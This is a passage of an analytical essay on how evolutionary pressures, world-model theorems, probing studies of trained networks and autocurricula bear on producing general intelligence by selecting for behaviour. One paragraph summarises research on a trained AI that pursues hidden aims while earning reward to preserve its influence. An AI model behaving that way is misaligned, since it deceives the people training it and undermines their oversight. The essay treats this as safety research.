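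The choice of regression also matters in Dunbar's recent work. In *What Relative Neocortex Size Tells Us About Social Evolution*, a manuscript that cites work from 2025, he measures how much neocortex each primate has beyond what its total brain size predicts. This accounts for 9.6% of the variation in group size under ordinary regression, but he reports 74.9% under reduced major axis regression, which allows for error in both variables. Fitting a different line doesn't change the correlation between two variables, so the higher figure can't mean that the neocortex explains three-quarters of the variation. The 1993 result used a different measure and may still hold, but a relationship that depends this much on the measure is an unreliable guide to what a designer should copy.

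Even a strong correlation between group size and neocortex size would not show which caused the other. Dunbar thinks that habitats determine how large a group needs to be, and that large groups then select for a larger neocortex. But brains could also have grown for some other reason and then let animals live in larger groups.

### Finding food

Ecological accounts hold that selection favoured skill at finding, storing and processing food. *Primate comparative neuroscience using magnetic resonance imaging* outlines one version, in which early primates fed on insects, nectar and flowers at the ends of small branches. These foods are rich in calories, but where and when they are available varies. The simulated animal living off regrowing bushes faced a similar problem. Selection for foraging would produce general ability if the memory, forecasting and dexterity that help with food also help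 with other tasks. But fruit trees don't evolve to be harder to find as monkeys get better at searching, so continued selection for greater skill would require a changing climate or new habitats.

The case for food became much stronger in 2017, when DeCasien, Williams and Higham published *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They compared living species and corrected for shared ancestry. Two closely related monkeys may both have large brains only because their common ancestor did, so counting them as independent cases would exaggerate the evidence.

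Later comparisons have given the social account more support, but they contradict the claim that food was unimportant. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O’Hara, 2021) found consistent links between diet and brain size in primates, and some evidence for sociality. In carnivores, home range size mattered most. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reached the conclusion in its title with a method that estimates the effects of adaptation and ancestry together.

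### The cognitive niche

John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed the cognitive niche in 1987, and the psychologist Steven Pinker later developed the idea. Plants defend themselves with poisons and shells, and animals with speed and camouflage, but these defences improve only over many generations. A person who understands how a defence works can get past it within a lifetime, perhaps by setting a trap or soaking the poison out of a root. Selection would then have favoured reasoning about cause and effect. Supporters call this ability improvisational intelligence, as opposed to the dedicated intelligence of animals whose ways of learning and deciding suit a particular environment.

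This account explains generality the most directly of the four, because the niche consists of handling situations no ancestor had met. Pinker adds that reasoning, language and cooperation evolved together, each making the others more valuable. A useful discovery is worth more to someone who can describe it to partners and expect something in return.

But supporters also tend to believe that the mind consists of many special-purpose mechanisms, since broad problems are much harder to solve than narrow ones. If they are right, a designer would need tasks varied enough to produce all of these mechanisms, and some pressure to combine them. The theory is also hard to test, because only one living species occupies the niche.

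### Learning from other people

Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, doubts that individuals are clever enough to survive by their own reasoning. In *The Secret of Our Success* he describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had long fed themselves. The explorers had brains as good as anyone's but lacked the knowledge that local people had built up over generations. On this view, selection favoured the ability to learn from others. Generality is then partly a property of the population, since a person can learn many different things from others only if others already know them.

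The psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues think shared intentionality makes this possible in humans. It includes forming joint goals, attending to the same thing together, and teaching. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested the idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same broad set of tasks to chimpanzees, orang-utans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about the physical world, but better than both species of ape on social problems. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, the children were better at understanding nonverbal communication, copying solutions and reading intentions.

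If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes on both kinds of task. But the comparison was not quite even, because the apes had to read the behaviour of human experimenters. It also can't show what happens after the age of two and a half. Herrmann told the Los Angeles Times that people need these social skills to acquire language and mathematics. Her results therefore fit the view that selection made humans unusually good at learning from others, and that their general abilities came later from being taught.

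Culture could also explain why large brains and large groups go together. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) modelled how culture could jointly drive larger brains, more social living and changes in the life cycle. Brain size and group size would then be correlated because both come from learning.

### Evolving a brain in a model

Comparisons between species can't easily separate causes from effects. In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) instead built a model in which brains evolve. The model divides a female's body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. The brain uses energy to learn and remember skills, and the skills bring in more energy. Evolution determines how much energy goes to growing each tissue at each age.

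González-Forero and Gardner modelled females who face four kinds of challenge in getting energy: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, alone against another individual, or in a pair against another pair. They tried every mix of these challenges to see which would produce a modern woman's brain of about 1.3 kg and body of about 50 kg. The best fit was 60% alone against nature, 30% with a partner against nature, 10% pair against pair, and no challenges against another individual.

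About 60% of the challenges that an individual faces in the model are environmental, though The Scientist's *What made human brains so big* treats the figure as the share of the increase in brain size that those challenges caused. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model because an individual can rely on her partner's skills instead of spending energy on growing her own brain. Competition can start an arms race like Humphrey's, but the race does not produce stable brains and bodies of human size. When rivals become too good at taking energy, growing a brain is no longer worthwhile, and individuals put their energy into reproducing early.

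Human-sized brains also require that skilled individuals keep benefiting from further learning. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could make this possible, since a young person surrounded by experts always has more to learn. But their model does not simulate culture directly, so this remains an interpretation.

David Geary, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, called the conclusion about social pressures "surprising and likely premature" and questioned whether the model captures how hard group life is. The model treats skill as a single quantity, useful only for getting energy, and leaves out lies, reputations and changing alliances. It can therefore test whether competition for energy makes brains larger, but not Humphrey's main claim that social life makes thinking more flexible.

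González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, extended the model to follow evolution over time. The adult brain grows from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg, yet nothing selects for it directly. Survival in the model is constant, and fertility depends only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs. At each step, the change in brain size is proportional to

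Σⱼ *L*ⱼ × *s*ⱼ

where *s*ⱼ is the strength of selection for follicles at age *j*. *L*ⱼ measures how far inherited changes in brain size go together with changes in follicle number at that age. If *L*ⱼ is zero at every age, the brain doesn't evolve at all. Difficult foraging combined with lasting benefits from learning makes *L*ⱼ positive late in life, so mutations that enlarge the brain also tend to increase fertility. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, call the human brain's size in this model a spandrel, the biologists' term for a by-product of selection for something else.

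This is a weaker objection to selecting for useful behaviour than it sounds, because skill still brings in the energy that follicles require, so it is useful even though it is not part of the fitness measure. A designer who scores a simulated animal only on the food it eats relies on the same indirect effect. The by-product result also depends on the assumption that a better brain does not improve survival, and González-Forero notes that researchers could add direct selection for cognitive ability.

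The model's sensitivity to its starting point is more worrying. The same challenges that produce human brains in one run can cause a population with small-bodied ancestors to lose its brains altogether. A designer could therefore copy the right pressures and still fail by starting with the wrong system.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model with fossils. Its path to *Homo sapiens* fits fairly well, but its Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early, and its *Homo habilis* brains swing between 400 g and nearly 1 kg before settling. Data directly determine only 12 of the model's 26 adjustable numbers. The change that might reflect culture falls between *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*, which is encouraging because stone tools suggest that cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last, began at about that time. González-Forero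 and Gómez-Robles still call their answer relatively uncertain, because no competing model has been compared with fossils in the same way.

### Why brain size is a weak measure of cognition

Most of this evidence concerns brain size because fossils preserve skulls but no direct record of thought. Size is a partial guide to cognition, since larger brains tend to have more neurons. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compare this to artificial neural networks, which perform better with more adjustable connections if the architecture stays the same. But evolution changed the brain's architecture as well as its size.

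Much of the brain also does work that has little to do with reasoning. Dunbar's manuscript reports that primates that swing through trees have a large cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Total brain volume reflects both that demand and any demand for planning or social skill, so it can hide real effects. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* reports no link between sociality and total brain size, but more social species have a relatively larger cerebrum and a smaller cerebellum.

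*Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* compares 11 social and ecological variables with the size of the whole brain and of two regions behind the forehead. The distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how hard it is to find food, predicted all three sizes. Population density, a rough measure of social complexity, mattered about as much as distance for one region but had no significant effect on the other. Different pressures may have shaped different abilities, which would help to explain why studies of total brain size disagree.

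Dividing brain size by body size also causes problems. A species' relative brain size can increase because its body shrank, as happens in González-Forero and Gardner's model when competition between groups increases. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* reports that changes in body size seem to come before changes in brain size, so a species whose body has changed but whose brain has not yet followed could look unusually large- or small-brained. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo* (Will, Krapp and colleagues, 2021) found that brain and body size also responded to different features of the environment over the last million years.

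The toddlers in Herrmann's study already had much larger brains than chimpanzees, but no clear advantage on physical problems. This result is perhaps the clearest warning that a pressure can enlarge brains without producing the general thinking a designer wants.

### What a designer would have to copy

The four accounts can all be partly true. Humphrey himself thought that technical knowledge became useful when our ancestors moved to the savanna. In his account, children then needed longer schooling, which made societies more complicated, and living in them required more intelligence. If each step was necessary, a world with only one of these pressures might produce the equivalent of a wolf or a fruit-eating monkey. That could be why no other species has reached human-level intelligence, and it would support Ngo's hard paths hypothesis.

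Unlike nature, designers can combine pressures deliberately, but they would still have to find the right combination. Even with only González-Forero and Gardner's four kinds of challenge, there are 286 ways to divide an animal's time among them in steps of ten percentage points. Rerunning evolution in full for each would take 286 times the computation of a single run. Designers could abandon poor mixes early, but only if they could recognise early progress towards general thinking. The brain's evolution offers little help with that, because brain size is a poor sign of general thinking.

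If much of human cognitive ability comes from culture, selecting better individuals would not be enough to reproduce it. A designer would also need a population that lasts for many generations, young agents with time to learn, and some way for agents to learn from each other. Early results could underestimate what a system can learn. People with brains like ours lived for most of human history without algebra, so a system capable of learning algebra might show no sign of this if tested alone with nothing to learn from. Designers could supply culture by training the system on human text, but most of its knowledge would then come from people rather than from selection for useful behaviour.

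## When useful behaviour requires a model of the world

Selection rewards what an animal or a program does, and reflexes, which are fixed reactions to signals, can achieve a great deal. The simulated animal that lives off regrowing bushes might survive by turning towards anything green. Supporters of selecting for useful behaviour expect it to also acquire a world model that lets it predict the results of its actions. Selection will favour this only if a model helps the animal in a way that reflexes can't.

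### When it pays to respond at all

The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed the environmental complexity thesis in *Naturalism and teleology*, the first chapter of a 1996 book. The thesis is that cognition exists because it helps an agent cope with a complex environment. He uses "complexity" to mean variety, so an environment is complex if it can be in many different states.

Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*, writes that Godfrey-Smith sets two conditions for cognition to be worth having. Something that matters to the organism must vary, and that variation must correlate with something the organism can sense. Seth also stresses that the thesis makes complexity necessary but not sufficient for cognition. Organisms can cope with a varied world in other ways, such as by always being poisonous instead of watching for predators.

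A simple case shows when a flexible response is worthwhile. Suppose an animal can search one bank of a river each day, and the food is on the left bank on 60% of days. If it always goes left, it scores 0.6 on average. Following a smell that indicates the correct bank 80% of the time would raise its score to 0.8, so a nose is worthwhile only if growing and using it reduces the score by less than 0.2.

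Suppose instead that the food is on the left bank on 90% of days. Always going left then scores 0.9, which beats following the smell even with no penalty for having a nose. Over 100 days, the smell would wrongly point right on 18 of the 90 left-bank days and correctly point right on 8 of the other 10, so when it points right, the food is still more likely to be on the left. In the first case, the smell points right on 44 days and is correct on 32 of them, so it is worth following.

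The calculation changes if some mistakes are worse than others. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, modelled a jellyfish that can either swim hard all the time, which protects it from predators but wastes energy, or grow touch sensors and flee only when they detect something. Sensors pay if

*G*(1 − *f*) − *Hm* > *K*

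where *G* is the expected gain from never fleeing needlessly, *f* is the rate of false alarms, *H* is the expected loss from never detecting a predator, *m* is the rate of missed predators and *K* is the cost of the sensors. In one of their examples *G* is about 5 and *H* is 10. Take a sensor that costs 1.2 and is right 73% of the time in both directions. The left side comes to about 0.9, so the jellyfish would do better without it. If the jellyfish instead flees at the slightest touch, it misses only 12% of predators but has false alarms 49% of the time. The left side rises to about 1.35, and the same sensor now pays, even though the jellyfish makes more mistakes overall.

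Turner and colleagues conclude that a poor sensor is less of a barrier to the first steps of cognition than biologists had thought. The sensor can also improve. In *The signal detection model*, a later chapter of the 1996 book, Godfrey-Smith no longer assumes that the reliability of an organism's cues is fixed.

Some experimental evidence supports the role of reliability. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of what young animals know without being taught, describes work in which Dunlap and Stephens paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or an odour for dozens of generations of fruit flies. The flies' ability to learn an association came to depend on how reliable it had been for their ancestors. This is selection on an inner loop, since the flies evolved a tendency to learn.

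### Why responding is not yet modelling

None of the behaviour described so far requires a model of the world. An animal that follows a scent needs only a link from smell to movement, even if selection has tuned that link well.

Seth criticises Godfrey-Smith for using the word "cognition" so loosely that it hides this gap between behaviour and the mechanism behind it. His main illustration is Herbert Simon's imaginary ant on a beach, which turns right when there is a clump of sand to its left and left when there is one to its right. Someone who can't see the clumps may credit the ant with an intricate mind because its path is intricate, but the path gets its shape from the sand. Cricketers provide a real example. A fielder could catch a ball by predicting where it will land, but it is easier to run so that the tangent of his angle of gaze rises at a steady rate, which ensures that he meets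 the ball before it reaches the ground.

Biologists can reply that evolution is evidence of a connection. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* points out that the animals with the most flexible behaviour belong to groups that evolved complex nervous systems separately, including vertebrates, molluscs and arthropods. This supports a general tendency, but it doesn't show that any particular clever act needs a model, as the example of the fielder illustrates.

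The thesis also has critics who think it overstates the environment's role. Keijzer and Arnellos, in *The animal sensorimotor organization*, deny that a varied environment is enough to explain how animal cognition began, and put more weight on the organism's own organisation. Godfrey-Smith, in *Complexity revisited*, still sees value in the thesis but regrets presenting it as a purely external explanation. For designers, this suggests that a varied environment may not help a system with the wrong body or architecture.

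Reflexes look least adequate when an agent has many different goals. One set of reactions might get the simulated animal to the nearest ripe bush, but it would need a second set to reach the far bush before the rival does, and a third to lead the rival away and then double back. The world responds to actions in the same way in all these tasks, so an agent that knows how it responds can use that knowledge for every goal, including new ones. In 2025 a group at Google DeepMind formalised this intuition as a theorem.

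### What a competent agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. They assume an environment with these properties:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent has at least two actions.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, given enough time.
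- The probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes.
- The agent sees the whole state and does not choose its actions at random.

A goal is a condition to meet now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence, such as when a cleaning robot must eventually reach the kitchen and then immediately turn on the dishwasher. They can also be combined as alternatives, such as mending a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

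The definition of competence has two parameters, *n* and δ. An agent is competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.25 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, a competent agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. The definition does not depend on how the agent works or how it was trained.

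In this setting, a world model is a list of estimated transition probabilities, the chances that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. These estimates are enough to simulate the environment.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof gives a method for working out these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes, and an investigator wants to learn this figure from a competent agent that already knows it. The investigator gives the agent a goal that it can meet by achieving either of two options. Both require it to go to the closed door and push it on ten separate occasions, but the door must open at most *r* times for the first option and more than *r* times for the second. The two options begin with different actions, so the agent's first move shows which one it is pursuing.

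After that first move, skill makes no difference, because the agent can only keep returning to the door and pushing. Its choice is effectively a bet on how often the door opens.

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* openings | Chance of more than *r* openings | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than 6 |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most 7 |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most 8 |

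As the investigator raises *r*, a perfect agent switches bets at 7, so the investigator estimates the probability as 7 out of 10. An imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ at 0.5, it may take the worse bet only if that bet is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. That is true at 6 and 7 but not at 5 or 8, so the agent must switch at 6, 7 or 8.

With more pushes, the proportion of openings stays closer to 70%, and fewer of the bets are close. Even a rather incompetent agent then has to get most of them right. If the true probability is *P*, Richens and colleagues show that the error in the estimate is at most

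√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the door, 2*P*(1 − *P*) is 0.42. If the agent is competent at goals up to depth 101 with δ at 0.1, the bound is √(0.42 / 90), or about 0.07, so the estimate must lie between 0.63 and 0.77. Halving the bound requires roughly four times the depth. For an agent with δ at 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.2.

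The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the door jams on one push in a hundred, the same formula allows an error of about 0.015, which is larger than the probability of a jam. (The jam has to be reversible, because the formula assumes the agent can get back to every state.) A competent agent may therefore know nothing about rare events. Evolution has the same weakness, since a danger that few ancestors met exerts little selection.

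Richens and colleagues tested the recipe in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour, and agents trained on longer recordings could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the formal definition of competence. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts for competent agents. These results are encouraging, but the test world was very small.

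### Why short-sighted agents are exempt

An agent whose goals concern only the next step can act optimally without a model of the world. Richens and colleagues prove this by constructing an agent that is optimal for every such goal whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

An agent that wants a door open at the next step needs to know only that pushing is more likely to work than kicking. It will push whether the chances of success are 70% and 40% or 20% and 1%. The exact chances matter when it has to decide whether to keep trying the door or walk round to another entrance, because it then has to compare chains of events.

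This helps to explain how Brooks's robots managed with layers of simple reactions and no central model. Herbert collected drink cans and could not be given any other task, so the theorem doesn't apply to it and it isn't a counterexample. But Richens and colleagues reject Brooks's larger hope that the same approach would scale up to general intelligence without learning a model.

The exemption also matters for task design. Scoring an agent on a week's food, in a landscape where eating now affects what is left later in the week, creates some selection pressure for a world model. There is no such pressure if each bite is scored separately and has no consequences beyond it.

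### Adding chance and hidden information

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely observe their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

The extension to randomness requires δ to be below one half, because an agent can toss a coin to choose between the two bets. One of the bets must come true, so this succeeds half the time, which is at least half as good as the best possible choice. Such an agent would meet the definition with δ at 0.5, but its choices would reveal nothing. When δ is below one half, the model can still be recovered, though less accurately than from an agent that may not randomise. For the door, with δ at 0.1 and depth 201, the bound is about 0.07 for an agent that may randomise and 0.05 for one that may not.

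Cifuentes also reduces the range of goals the agent has to master. The original proof uses goals with a great many alternatives, because a door can open seven times out of ten in many different orders. His proof uses goals with only two alternatives, such as having the door open on three pushes out of three or stay shut on five out of five. The number of goals covered by the assumption still grows exponentially with depth, but not as an exponential of an exponential. For agents that don't randomise, the error also shrinks faster.

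Surprisingly, the result about hidden information holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states of the world, and the best way to pursue them without being able to tell those states apart is to make the first choice and then wander at random until the required events have happened. An agent can therefore succeed without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent that could observe nothing useful would not need to know the underlying world at all. He adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less. Animals starve if they wander for too long, so this extension does not closely match the conditions under which they evolved.

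### What the theorems leave out

The theorems assume that an agent is already competent, which is what selection is supposed to achieve. Their definition of competence includes a good deal of generality within one environment. If selection produces an agent that can pursue almost any goal in its world, the agent must contain a model of that world. Neither paper shows that training on a limited set of tasks produces such an agent, and a system may do very well on its training tasks through shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

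Simple navigation goals are enough for Richens and colleagues' proof, so they propose that an animal that had to solve such tasks at the first attempt, perhaps because failure meant death, would need a model of the world. The model could then support many other abilities, and biologists might not need social complexity or uncertain food supplies to explain how these arose. This goes too far, because something still has to make an animal face many goals that take several steps to reach and where failure does serious harm. Rivals and scattered fruit could do this, so the theorem is better seen as explaining why such pressures would produce models than as an alternative to those pressures.

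Social life also fits the assumptions badly. Transition probabilities have to stay the same, but a rival that learns will respond differently tomorrow. Treating the rival's memory as part of the state of the world would restore the assumption, but it would add an enormous number of states that the agent can't see.

A model that serves every goal in one world may not be enough in another. Richens and colleagues contrast their theorem with earlier work by Richens and Everitt, who showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Suppose an agent has noticed that two lights always come on together. It can plan well without knowing whether the first switches on the second or the reverse. But if someone removes one of the bulbs, the agent needs to know which light controls the other to predict whether the remaining one will still come on.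 General intelligence requires this kind of transfer to changed worlds, which is a more demanding test than achieving many goals in one world. This is one reason researchers train agents in many worlds.

Finally, the theorem shows that the agent's policy, meaning its whole pattern of choices, contains a model, but not that the agent consults a model when it chooses. The information might be spread through thousands of separate habits, and only an investigator with the recipe could put it together. The theorem is still stronger than the best-known earlier result of the kind, the "good regulator" theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues observe that a controller that does the same thing in every state can satisfy that earlier theorem.

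### What behaviour leaves undetermined

The philosopher Ned Block described the extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour, and a machine stores them all. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would converse as well as the programmers could, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence because it only looks up replies. He concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

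The world-model theorem does not show that a competent agent thinks. A table that listed a good action for every history and every goal would meet the theorem's definition of competence, so the theorem implies that it would contain a world model. It would contain one in the sense that someone could extract it from the table, much as someone could work out a country's geography from a complete set of railway timetables.

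No selection process could find such a table, however. If a conversation allowed ten sensible choices for each word, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system must be vastly smaller than the table, so it has to exploit regularities in the task. This is the best defence of the strategy against Block. But a system can exploit regularities without thinking in any recognisable way, and AI researchers disagree about which methods training tends to produce.

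*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes an influential argument that training will produce models that search, meaning that they consider many possible actions or plans and return the best. The argument is that hard tasks need complicated behaviour, training favours compact solutions, and a search procedure is a compact way to generate complicated behaviour. For example, a chess program that looks ahead can be much shorter than a list of good moves.

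*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes the second step. A short program may take a very long time to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order, is probably close to the shortest sorting program, but it is too slow to be useful. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output. The post's example network has about 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions. Any computation a network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for running a better set of direct responses. Training also does little to reward short descriptions, since modern networks have far more adjustable weights than they need.

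Human evolution differs on this point because a brain has far more connections than there are genes to specify them, so evolution favoured compact solutions. If search arises because solutions must be compact, human evolution may be a poor guide to what gradient descent will do. This is a serious problem for anyone who argues directly from evolution to today's methods.

The post allows that training might still select for search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. Its argument also doesn't rule out systems that represent an outcome and steer towards it, as a thermostat does in a very simple way. So the argument counts more against one kind of planning than against world models.

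In the comments on the post, the researcher John Wentworth objected that it equates search with brute force. People solving hard problems rarely list thousands of options. They break a problem into parts and look for analogies, which Wentworth counts as search because it works on a very wide range of problems. Another commenter thought search was central to what people can do. The post's author replied that humanity's success owes more to accumulated culture than to individual problem-solving. The commenter accepted that culture matters but doubted that a bundle of rules of thumb could build a steam engine. Part of the disagreement is about terminology, but the commenter has a point about novelty, since rules of thumb have to come from past cases. The fixed budget also describes AI less accurately than it did in 2022, because language models now often write out long workings before they answer,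 which gives them many more steps to try and discard ideas.

Motives raise the same problem as mechanisms. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researchers at Redwood Research, treat training as a process that acts on the patterns of thought inside a system. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. Several quite different motives meet this condition equally well. A system might want reward for its own sake, it might want something else and earn reward because that helps it keep its influence, or it might have a patchwork of drives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour together.

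If these systems all behave alike in training, they will get the same scores. Which one emerges then depends on which is easiest to reach through training, and that depends partly on what was in the system at the start. The simulated animal has a small version of this problem, because one that wants food and one that wants to visit certain bushes may eat equally well until the bushes move.

### What researchers find inside trained networks

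Researchers can also look for a world model inside a network, rather than infer one from its behaviour. They often use a probe, a small program trained to read some fact about the world from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the network must carry information about that fact in some form.

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Othello is a board game in which players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. The researchers trained a small network, similar to a language model, to predict the next move in about 20 million randomly generated games. The network saw each game only as a list of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Almost every move it predicted was legal.

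Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The probes were wrong about 2% of the time, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The comparison matters because a powerful probe might work out the board by itself. The researchers also altered the internal activity so that a probe would report a disc of the other colour on one square. The network's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, which shows that it was using the information. When the researchers excluded a quarter of possible games from training and tested the network on those, it still predicted legal moves, so memorised games can't explain the result.

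This is good evidence that a system selected only for its outputs can learn to represent the state those outputs depend on. But the network represents the current state of the board, and Richens and colleagues distinguish such representations from world models in their sense, which predict what an action will lead to. A later paper, *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024), reports that the network works out the board through many local rules, each covering a few squares in particular circumstances, instead of one general procedure for flipping discs.

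Othello-GPT learned to predict moves rather than to win, so an agent trained on reward is a closer test of selecting for useful behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied one in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. It had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck by pushing one into a corner. Nobody had given the agent a model of the game or a planning procedure. The researchers used probes and found information in its network about the routes along which it would later push the boxes. When they altered this information, the agent carried out the altered plan. It also did better when it had extra time to compute before its first move. The network ran several rounds of computation for each move, so it could have carried out something like search, and the puzzles varied too much for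 a fixed route to work. These conditions are close to those in which, according to the sceptical post, search should appear.

Other tests show that a system can perform well with a poor model of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks proposed legal turns almost every time and usually found valid routes between places. Probes could recover the taxi's current location in most cases. By the usual standards, these results would show that the networks had learned the street map.

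The researchers then checked whether the networks' answers were consistent with any map. Two journeys that have reached the same corner and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, while journeys that have reached different corners should differ in at least one. The networks often failed these tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map that the directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over others. The flaws also had practical effects, since closing 1% of the streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%, according to Vafa.

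A 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reported a similar gap in physics. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets until it predicted their positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's law of gravity, but its answers implied a nonsensical law that changed depending on the solar systems the researchers used.

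These failures don't contradict the world-model theorems. A taxi network that fails when a street is closed is not competent at a wide range of goals in Manhattan, so the theorems don't imply that it has a good map. The failures show that a high score on the tasks used for selection is weak evidence of a coherent model. A successful probe isn't enough either, since a network can represent its current position and still have an incoherent model of where it can go next.

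The training data made a large difference. Networks trained only on efficient taxi routes had the worst maps, while one trained on random routes through the city did much better on the consistency tests. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed and one trained on championship games did not. Experts encounter only a small part of the possible situations, so a system can match them without learning what happens in the rest. A designer who selects only for expert performance in familiar conditions may therefore get a system that performs well without a model of the world. This is a good reason to keep putting the system in situations where its current behaviour fails.

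## How other agents and generated worlds supply the tasks

Any fixed task eventually runs out of situations where a system's current behaviour fails, so a designer who wants to keep challenging the system needs a steady supply of new ones. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a one-player version of the board game Go. The player places black stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and a learner that has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the game becomes real Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

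Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind call the shortage of good tasks the "problem problem". Researchers can build more one-player worlds, but the work resembles designing video games, and an agent becomes only as clever as its worlds require.

Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, similarly argue that recorded data limits what a program can learn. A program trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted the result. An agent that acts produces its own data, but in a small, unchanging world it soon starts repeating the same actions and stops learning. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) raises the same concern about current AI agents, which are competent only in the kinds of situation their fixed training data covers.

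Designers have two main ways to get more tasks without writing each one. They can let agents create tasks for one another, or they can have a program generate whole worlds.

### How agents set each other tasks

An autocurriculum is a sequence of new challenges that agents produce by adapting to one another. For Leibo and colleagues, a challenge is any change in how well one behaviour works compared with the alternatives. Suppose the simulated animal has learned a good route round its bushes. If the rival learns to reach the third bush first, that route becomes less valuable and another may be better. Once the animal changes its route, the rival has to adapt in turn.

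A reinforcement learning agent normally has to divide its time between exploiting the best actions it knows and exploring others that might be better. An agent with a rival can always do what currently seems best and still meet new situations, because the rival keeps changing what is best. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

Agents that learn by training against each other also keep the difficulty about right. A beginner trained against a grandmaster would lose every game, so the reward would never show which moves were better. In self-play, an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent is about as skilled as it is.

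Challenges can also come from inside a group. Suppose eight animals share the bushes, and stripping a bush slows its regrowth. An extra berry is worth 1 to the animal that picks it, but the group loses 4 in future growth, shared equally. The picker gains 1 and loses 0.5, so it benefits from picking. But if all eight animals pick an extra berry, each gains 1 and loses 4.

The group could punish greedy pickers, but punishing takes effort, and each animal would rather leave it to the others. A rule against shirking would need enforcing too. Leibo and colleagues call challenges from rivals exogenous and those within a group endogenous. They argue that solving one problem of cooperation tends to create another, so a group can generate a growing series of tasks even without outside rivals.

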